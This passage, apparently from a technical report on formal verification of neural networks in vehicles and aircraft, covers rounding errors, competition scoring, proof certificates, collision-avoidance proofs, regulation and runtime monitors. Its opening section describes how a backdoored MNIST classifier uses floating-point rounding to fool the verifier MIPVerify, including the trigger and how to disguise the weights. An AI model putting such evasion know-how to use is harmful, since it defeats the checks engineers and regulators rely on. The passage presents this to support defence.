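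MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict for every version of this network that Zombori and colleagues tried, with each of three solvers. Weights of 10^17 would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the file, so they also spread them over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only a little above 2. MIPVerify was still wrong on the disguised networks in more than 90% of the tests with the smallest ω, and in all tests with larger values.

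They then used the unit as a switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to the digit it recognises, so that a 3 becomes a 4. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause errors on 100% of the test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

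The same trick works in the opposite direction. Suppose the deployed software computes (ω + 1) − ω and gets 0, while the exact result is 1. An attacker can design the network to behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic will then prove that the network is safe, and the proof will be correct for the exact network but not for the deployed one. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier has to model the deployed arithmetic. Such a network could behave well on the machine used for testing and badly on the one in the vehicle if their arithmetic differs.

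### Defences against rounding errors

Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence against their own attack: randomly change every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and their sum is typically in the tens of millions, positive or negative, so adding 1 makes no difference. If the sum is negative, the backdoor stays off. If it is positive, the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. Engineers who use this defence should deploy the altered network, since that is the one they verified. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks could get around the defence.

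Another defence is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that the margin guarantees nothing unless someone has proved that it covers the rounding errors. For the small network N, 32-bit arithmetic can change the output by at most about 2.4·10^−7, so an exact proof of y ≤ 2.099 also proves y ≤ 2.1 for the deployed version. Such bounds are harder to keep small in deep networks, where errors can grow from layer to layer.

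A verifier can instead account for rounding by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. In the three-digit example, adding a, b and c in that order gives a lower bound of 1.00 and an upper bound of 1.02, so the output lies between 0 and 0.02, a range that contains all three results in the table. The bounds still depend on how the network runs. Jia and Rinard note that switching to Winograd convolution or to numbers with fewer digits could invalidate them, and recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. Computing with exact fractions would eliminate the verifier's own rounding errors, but it is slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

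Quantization can eliminate the problem. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact sum is a multiple of some number s. As long as the rounding error stays below s/2, the software can recover the exact sum by rounding the computed one to the nearest multiple of s. For example, if s = 0.01 and the error is at most 0.004, a sum computed as 0.374 must be exactly 0.37. The verifier and the network then compute the same function, but verification methods for quantized networks are less developed.

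Whichever defence engineers choose, they should specify the query's arithmetic with the number types that Roy and colleagues describe, because the type `real` does not cover rounding.

### Replaying counterexamples

Rounding also affects the result of running a counterexample, so even this test may not be decisive. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some tools gave an output that differed from the organisers' own calculation, and that others gave none. The organisers therefore ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them from the inputs.

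Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that failed to meet a required condition by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the question being checked. For example, suppose both inputs to N lie between −1 and 1, and the property y ≤ 2 holds over that range. If the rules allow an input error of 0.0001, a tool can return x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 2.0002. The organisers would then have to accept both this "violated" verdict and another tool's correct proof that the property holds.

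The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs. The organisers run each proposed input on a processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and sort the results as follows:

| Input | Recalculated output | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| within the allowed range | violates the property exactly | correct, and refutes other tools' "holds" verdicts |
| within the allowed range | misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | full points, but does not refute a "holds" verdict |
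| outside the allowed range | any | not a valid counterexample |

For N and y ≤ 2, the input (1, 0) gives exactly y = 2 and falls in the middle row, so a tool could earn full points for reporting a violation of a property that holds. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise. Without the tolerance, they would penalise tools whose counterexamples are mathematically correct but fail in ONNX Runtime because of rounding.

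An engineer can avoid this compromise by running the counterexample on the software and hardware that will control the vehicle. If it violates the property there, the property is false for the deployed system, regardless of the result in exact arithmetic. If it violates the property only in the verifier's calculation, the margin is too small to rely on.

### Benchmarks with known answers

On most competition problems, a wrong "holds" verdict is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks are constructed in a way that avoids this problem.

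Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Each formula becomes a network much as in the NP-hardness proof described earlier, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has two outputs, one for the clauses and one that is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. The query requires this second output to be at most 0, which rules out inputs such as 0.99999, so the benchmark tests numerical accuracy as well as logic.

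SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples described in the first section, comes from the developers of α,β-CROWN. It exposes tools that report a property as true just because their attack found no counterexample. The 2026 version appears to contain true properties too, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: correct | SAT ReLU: penalties | SoundnessBench: correct | SoundnessBench: penalties |
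|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The two benchmarks make up less than 5% of the regular track, yet they account for every penalty that α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple received there. As in the overall results, some of these penalties may be for "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample.

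The organisers have not yet used the known answers for scoring but plan to explore this.

Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the calculated bounds. For example, if a verifier calculated the bound y ≤ 1.9 for N, the input (1, 0) would expose the error, because it gives y = 2. This check takes little compute, but it detects a wrong bound only if one of the samples produces a value that violates it.

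### Farkas certificates

A proof certificate can show that a particular "holds" verdict is correct, which testing the verifier cannot do. The certificate records why the query has no solution, in a form that a small, separate program can check. The verifier need not be free of bugs, because the checker will reject an invalid certificate.

The certificate is easiest to understand for a single case in which every ReLU has a fixed state. The remaining conditions are linear, and if they contradict each other, then by Farkas' lemma we can multiply them by constants and add them up so that all variables cancel and an obviously false statement remains.

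Take N, the query y ≥ 2.5 and the case where both units are on:

| Condition | Written as | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| violation | y − 2.5 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| output layer | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 1 |
| unit 1 is on | x1 + x2 − h1 = 0 | 1 |
| unit 2 is on | x1 − x2 − h2 = 0 | 1 |
| x1 is at most 1 | 1 − x1 ≥ 0 | 2 |

Multiplying each line by its constant and adding the results gives −0.5 ≥ 0. This is false, so no input satisfies all five conditions. The multipliers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 are the certificate.

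*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a short checking procedure for conditions written as inequalities. The procedure confirms that no multiplier is negative, that all variables cancel and that the remaining constant gives a contradiction. The checker uses exact fractions, so its own calculation has no rounding errors. The paper also proves that a case with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The example has five variables and uses five multipliers.

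A solver that works in floating point may return slightly wrong multipliers, and then the variables do not cancel exactly. Marabou uses a version of the lemma that tolerates this. It applies multipliers only to the equations and then uses the bounds on each variable. With multipliers of 1, the three equations above add up to 2·x1 − y = 0. But x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0. If rounding changed the multiplier for unit 1 to 0.99, the sum would be

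1.99·x1 − 0.01·x2 + 0.01·h1 − y = 0.

Since x2 is at least −1 and h1 is at most 2, the left side is at most −0.48. The certificate still works.

### Proofs for a whole query

A proof for the whole query is a tree. Each branching point splits on whether a unit is on or off, and each leaf contains a certificate for its case. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that each leaf's certificate proves a contradiction.

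For N and y ≥ 2.5, three leaves are enough. The case with unit 1 off needs no further split, because y then equals h2, which is at most 2. The linear conditions give x1 − x2 ≤ 2, but deriving h2 ≤ 2 from this requires a separate rule that a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2. The proof records such a step as a lemma, which the checker also has to verify.

Marabou has been able to produce such proofs since 2022. It records every lemma as soon as it derives it, including many that turn out to be unnecessary, so the proofs become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to shorten them.

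They first work backwards from each contradiction, keep the lemmas it uses and the lemmas those depend on, and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. In the case with unit 1 off, y would have to be at least 2.5 but cannot exceed 2, which leaves 0.5 to spare. If the solver had started with the rough bound h2 ≤ 2.3, that bound would already give a contradiction, so the lemma h2 ≤ 2 could go. (As printed, their algorithm may also use up the whole of the spare amount, which would leave no contradiction. A checker would catch this.)

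The table shows averages for four of their six benchmarks, before and after both steps. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Seconds to verify | Seconds to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 3 |
| MNIST images (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
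| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

On the image networks, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Minimising the proofs slowed verification of these networks by 24%, or by 10% with a variant that chooses lemmas in a different order.

The memory savings matter even more, because they let the verifier solve more queries. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per query, the original method solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting unused lemmas eliminated the memory failures and raised the number solved to 151. Adding the second step made the proofs shorter but lowered the number solved to 148, because some queries ran out of memory again. The best competition tools settle every ACAS Xu problem within two minutes, but they don't produce proofs. Isac and colleagues say they included every competition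 benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and none of these uses a network with millions of parameters.

Faster verifiers could produce certificates too. The lines and multipliers that CROWN and its successors use are also combinations of linear inequalities, and Gokavarapu proposes exporting them as fractions for an exact checker. NeuralSAT's developers have published their own method for generating and checking proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, a long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "holds" verdicts.

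The checker could also contain bugs, but it is much smaller than a verifier. Its developers can write it in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and prove that it accepts only valid certificates. Even then, a valid certificate proves a result only about the equations it contains. It does not show that these equations match the network file, that rounding in the deployed network is harmless, or that the property expresses the original requirement.

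### Checklist for a claim of verification

These questions help a reader judge a claim that a network "has been verified":

- What exactly is the property? The claim should give the input ranges, the output condition and the units. "Verified safe" is not a property.
- Can the check fail? Someone should confirm that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition, and that the verifier reports a violation when the property is deliberately made false.
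- Is the verified file the deployed one? Retraining, compression or extra layers added for the query make it a different network.
- How many queries ended in "unknown"? A report that lists only the proofs may omit the most difficult part of the input range.
- Does the method justify the word "proved"? Sampling and statistical methods can support a weaker claim, but some tools return "holds" for them too.
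- Which arithmetic does the result cover? The answer should name the number format and the software that runs the network, and explain why rounding cannot use up the margin.
- Did anyone replay the counterexamples on the deployed system?
- Who checked the "holds" verdicts? An independently checked proof is the best evidence. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker, especially if they share a solver or a method. All three solvers that Zombori and colleagues tested made the same mistake.
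- If the claim is about a vehicle, which equations of motion, disturbances and time span does it cover? It should also state whether the check includes the moments between commands.

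## What a verified property contributes to certifying an autonomous system

Regulators approve whole aircraft and cars, so a proof about a network is one piece of the evidence they consider. Developers present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument links hazards to system requirements, those requirements to properties of components, and each property to the evidence for it.

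### From a hazard to a proof

In the braking-car example from an earlier section, the hazard is hitting a stationary obstacle, and the proof has to show that the network commands full braking whenever the measured distance is 22.25 m or less.

| Claim in the safety case | Typical evidence | What a verifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | hazard analysis by engineers | nothing |
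| Full braking from 22.25 m stops the car in time | stopping-distance calculation | nothing, unless the query includes the car's motion |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², and the sensor is wrong by at most 2 m | track tests and sensor recordings | nothing |
| The network commands full braking at every measured distance up to 22.25 m | proof | the whole claim |
| The car runs the network that the engineers verified | file fingerprints, tests on the car's hardware | part of the claim, if the query models the deployed arithmetic |

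The set of properties can also be incomplete. A network that brakes fully at every distance satisfies the braking property, but it could stop a car on a motorway with nothing ahead and cause a collision from behind. A verifier won't report this unless a property forbids it.

In the Collins Aerospace talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) treats such unintended behaviour as the main obstacle to certifying networks. For ordinary flight software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A single weight does not correspond to any requirement, and tests reach full coverage of a network too easily. For example, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) switch both units of the small network N on and off, which counts as 100% coverage, but the outputs are only 1 and 0, so the tests don't show that N can return 2.

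*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), organises the safety argument around three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is the behaviour people need. Correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything the system does beyond its specification causes no unacceptable harm. A proof that a network satisfies a property mainly supports correctness.

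The study's example is a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to steer an aircraft towards the runway's centre line after touchdown. The study assigns the system design assurance level (DAL) A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. It concludes that analysing the system's model in isolation is not enough, and that the certification argument must connect the model's accuracy, robustness and training data to hazards at the level of the whole aircraft. The study is research and does not represent FAA policy.

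### Why sensible advice can still end in a collision

The second row of the table, which connects the network's property to the safety of the vehicle, is easy to get wrong. Consider a toy collision avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb if the aircraft is above the intruder and to descend if it is below. Every advisory points away from the intruder, so a verifier would prove the obvious property. Now suppose that the pilot follows each advisory one second late and that the aircraft moves 10 feet per second:

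| Time | Height above intruder | New advisory | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +5 feet | climb | descends, following the previous advisory |
| 1 s | −5 feet | descend | climbs |
| 2 s | +5 feet | climb | descends |

The pattern repeats forever, and the two aircraft never get more than 5 feet apart vertically. Without the delay, the aircraft would be 25 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

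Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found this kind of failure in a more realistic system. They describe properties such as those in *Reluplex* as "only sanity checks", since they do not guarantee safety over time. They studied two open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes: VerticalCAS, which an earlier section described, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Their method combines many small network queries with a model of the aircraft's motion:

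1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in it.
3. Assume that any of these advisories could come from any point in the cell, and calculate which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Repeat until a near midair collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

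A near midair collision here means aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. If the set of reachable states stops changing without including such a collision, it is an invariant and the proof covers all later times. For VerticalCAS, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft could first lose horizontal separation. The verifier ReluVal took 5.5 processor-hours to resolve 52.5 million queries for VerticalCAS and 227 processor-hours to resolve 14.8 billion for HorizontalCAS. The closed-loop proof needed these open-loop queries, although no single query established safety.

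| System | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | safe |
| VerticalCAS | acceleration within 6 ft/s² of the expected value | not proved |
| VerticalCAS | pilot responds up to 3 seconds late | not proved |
| VerticalCAS | the same delay, with a rule against repeated reversals | safe |
| HorizontalCAS | both aircraft turn at exactly the expected rates | safe, at least 1,046 feet apart |
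| HorizontalCAS | turn rates slightly different from expected | not proved |
| HorizontalCAS, retrained | turn rates within 0.2 degrees per second of expected | safe |
| HorizontalCAS | position measurements wrong by up to 5% | not proved |

A system that is "not proved" safe may still be safe, because the cells make the reachable set larger than the real one. But for the delayed pilot, Julian and Kochenderfer found that the proof failed because the network kept reversing its advice as the aircraft passed through the intruder's altitude, as in the toy example. They fixed this with a rule outside the network that keeps the previous advisory when the network would reverse a second time. Retraining HorizontalCAS had the drawback that the new networks issue more alerts.

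The successful proofs depend on narrow assumptions about other aircraft. The VerticalCAS analysis covers only intruders in level flight. In the first HorizontalCAS proof, the intruder flies exactly straight, although the designers planned for intruders turning at up to 1 degree per second. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that they had to limit the aircraft's motion more strictly because a proof must exclude every possible collision, while a probabilistic design can accept a small risk of one.

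The printed table of turn rates also gives strong left and strong right turns the wrong signs. This is probably only a misprint, but if the program contained the same mistake, the proof would be about an aircraft that turns the opposite way from the advice, and the network verifier could not detect this.

### Binding rules, proposals and voluntary standards

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, explains how formal methods can provide evidence for certifying ordinary software. Aviation's provisions for machine learning are newer, and most are not binding.

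| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | in force since August 2024 | binding, but reaches aircraft and cars mainly through sector rules |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | published in November 2025 | none while it is a proposal |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published in 2024 | guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | comments closed on 12 August 2026 | draft guidance |
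| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | described as forthcoming in August 2026 | voluntary industry standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in December 2024 | voluntary specification |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must test such systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The Act does not mention formal verification. Most of these duties do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but EU authorities must take them into account when they write rules for those sectors. Article 108 requires this for aviation.

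EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and acceptable means of compliance, which the agency will accept as ways of meeting a requirement. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and planned a three-month consultation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). This first proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply it to individual areas of aviation. Even after adoption, applicants can propose other means of compliance.

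EASA's concept papers describe in more detail the evidence the agency expects. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works with them. The draft Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds advanced automation, where the human user may be absent, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The papers require evidence about the whole operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no finite set of tests can certify correctness across a large input space, which gives formal methods an obvious role.

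Two standards organisations, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly writing ARP6983 / ED-324. Earlier drafts were numbered AS6983, and Christensen and colleagues still used that number in August 2026, in a passage about older work. Anyone relying on the standard will need to check its current status. Cofer's outline of the 2023 draft has four stages: train the model, verify it, implement it, and show that the implementation preserves the verified properties on the target hardware. The last stage is needed because the deployed network can differ from the verified one.

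The draft uses some terms differently from verification papers, which can mislead readers of those papers. In Cofer's outline, "stability" means that small input changes cause only small output changes, which verification researchers call local robustness. "Robustness" means acceptable behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain, and "generalisation" means acceptable behaviour on inputs between the training examples. A local robustness proof is therefore evidence for stability, but a reviewer looking for "robustness" may expect evidence about behaviour near the edge of the domain.

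For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but handle a situation badly. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument about the AI components, and developers can use a proof as part of the evidence. None of the documents in the table makes formal verification of a network a general requirement.

### The EASA and Collins Aerospace study

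ForMuLA, a joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace that ran from October 2021 to March 2023, gives the clearest official account of where proofs fit into certification. Its main example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft, similar to the networks in the Collins benchmark. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so the network does not control anything in flight.

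EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that these correspond to key certification objectives in the concept paper. The study combined formal methods with statistical techniques, which it also used to assess data quality. It proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", an approach the agency expects to accept.

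According to Collins Aerospace, the project also led EASA to change its guidance by splitting objective LM-11, on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model, into LM-11 and LM-12. The two kinds of stability need different evidence. A verifier that receives one finished network can check the trained model's stability, which means that small changes to the network's input produce similar outputs. It cannot check the learning algorithm's stability, because that depends on whether small changes to the training data produce a similar model.

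*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Collins, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) shows how engineers prepare such properties for a verifier. They wanted stability and monotonicity to hold over the whole input space, but to keep the queries manageable, they checked local versions around the points of the test dataset. They first tried to prove each property with approximate bounds, then searched for counterexamples by simulation.

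The network is still unverified outside the small regions around the test points. Kirov and colleagues leave calculating how well these local checks represent the global property to future work. This matters for a network with hundreds of inputs, because even thousands of small regions cover almost none of the input space. The proof for each region is exact, but whether those proofs support the conclusion that the whole network is stable depends on how representative the test data are.

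EASA lists scalability as the main remaining problem, especially for models with many inputs. Tools have improved since then. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN decided all 62 problems based on the Collins networks in VNN-COMP 2026. Those were local properties too, so the tools can now run individual checks quickly, but the inputs between the checked regions remain unverified.

### When the whole specification is known

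When a network only has to imitate a function that engineers already know, they can check the network's error on every input instead of choosing a few properties to verify. This also addresses unintended behaviour.

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace verified a neural network for an unnamed avionics function. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, engineers generate more data and divide the region further.

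Such a proof also needs a bound on how much the correct output can change within a region. Suppose the correct output is 10 at a sampled point and changes by at most 0.2 across the region. If the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 9.9 and 10.1, the error is at most 0.3. Like input splitting, the method suits functions with only a few bounded inputs.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center take another approach to collision avoidance. They run the network at every grid point of the original lookup table and, wherever its advisory is wrong, store the correct one in a smaller table called a "safety net". During flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, however badly the network was trained, although a worse network needs a larger safety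 net.

| System | Grid points the network gets right | Size of network and safety net |
|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's verification objectives by construction. But real encounters also fall between grid points. The HorizontalCAS table has 41 values for each angle, so neighbouring values are about 9 degrees apart. If the software rounds the intruder's direction to the nearest value, the position error can reach about 8% of the distance to the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their networks safe with errors of 5%.

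In an earlier version of the method, Damour and colleagues used formal verification to cover the space between grid points. They divided a reduced version of the problem, with fixed speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation, into 304,000 boxes. A fast bounding method handled most boxes, and they ran the solvers Reluplex and Planet on the rest. Any box without a proof went into the safety net. This approach covers a continuous region but requires many more queries.

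Showing that a network agrees with the table does not show that the table is safe. Exact agreement is also not always necessary to pass a closed-loop analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS networks passed theirs while giving the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time. The full ACAS Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in the HorizontalCAS table, so the sizes above do not indicate the scale of a real product.

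### The dispute over practical value

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification instead, describes formal verification as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons because it is NP-complete. It also objects that solvers need complete access to the network's weights.

Whether a network can be verified depends on the property as well as the network's size. The problem is NP-complete, but that describes only the hardest queries, and α,β-CROWN has proved narrow properties of an image network with 138 million parameters. Proving broad properties of large networks is still largely out of reach. Verification also requires access to the network, which is a problem mainly for outside assessors. A manufacturer has the weights, but a regulator without them would have to trust the manufacturer's result, since even checking a proof certificate requires the network's equations.

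A more serious criticism is that the properties that can be proved are often not the ones that matter. Local robustness covers small regions around chosen inputs, and the ACAS Xu properties do not rule out a collision. Cofer, who advocates formal methods, concedes that neural networks are most useful for perception but also hardest to verify there, because perception networks are large and their requirements are difficult to state. A proof is more realistic for ACAS Xu, but engineers could use a lookup table for that system and chose a network to save memory.

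Defenders of verification reply that proof attempts find real faults. Cofer reports that Collins engineers used Marabou on a collision avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This discovery is useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary testing would have missed the fault. For property φ8 in *Reluplex*, simulations had already found the error.

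A proof is more useful when failures must be very rare, because simulation then takes too many runs. For large aircraft, regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. To show by simulation, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in a billion fails, engineers would need about three billion runs without a failure. A proof covers every run in its model. But it cannot show that the whole system is that reliable if, for example, the sensor exceeds its assumed error once every 10,000 hours. Engineers still need statistics to support the assumptions, and these can be as hard to collect as the simulation results.

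Cofer suggests starting with the least and most critical functions. Where a failure would have only minor consequences, he would allow a complex network to be tested as a black box. For critical functions, he would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and would require a justification that they have no unintended behaviour. That justification could come from formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data. This division seems sensible and matches the evidence from small controllers, but it leaves camera-based functions such as the FAA study's runway system without a comparable route to approval.

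### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

A proof's assumptions can become false after approval, for example when brakes wear out. A runtime monitor is a program that checks such conditions while the system operates and triggers a safer response when one fails. For the braking car, engineers could use these monitors:

| Assumption | What to monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| speed of at most 15 m/s | measured speed | reduce power |
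| braking of at least 6 m/s² | estimated grip of the road | lower the speed limit |
| sensor error of at most 2 m | disagreement with a second sensor | slow down |
| a command every 0.1 s | time since the last command | brake |
| first measurement of any obstacle above 22.25 m | distance at which each obstacle first appears | brake fully |

The monitor has to act before the car needs the assumption, because if it detects ice only during an emergency stop, the car may already be too close. If the monitor detects in advance that the brakes can achieve only 3 m/s², it can lower the speed limit to 10.7 m/s. The car then needs about 19.1 m to stop, travels up to 1.1 m between commands and may be 2 m closer than measured, which adds up to just under 22.25 m. The existing proof about the network still applies, because it covers every speed up to 15 m/s.

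Other monitors check the system's behaviour directly. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design in which monitors detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The design draws on ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify conventionally. The network may still make mistakes, but the surrounding system is supposed to stop them from affecting safety. Engineers can then focus their proofs on the monitor and the switch, which are much simpler than the network.

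Cofer describes a demonstration with Boeing test aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around an intruding aircraft. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the two routes and selects one. The tests included a deliberately defective network and a moving weather cell.

This design needs its own safety case. The backup must be able to recover from any state in which the monitor hands over control, so the monitor must switch while a collision can still be avoided. The monitor also relies on sensors and predictions that may be wrong. If it switches too readily, the aircraft will rarely use the network. If the network and the backup share a faulty sensor, both may choose a dangerous route.

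For networks with a few numerical inputs, a monitor can check exactly whether the current input lies in the range covered by the proof. Camera images have no such simple boundary. Cofer's list of tools includes detectors for inputs that differ from the training data, but these are statistical and can miss an unfamiliar scene. If an obstacle first appears 10 m in front of the car, the monitor will detect it immediately but may be unable to prevent the collision. Recording such events still helps engineers learn how often the assumption fails on real roads.
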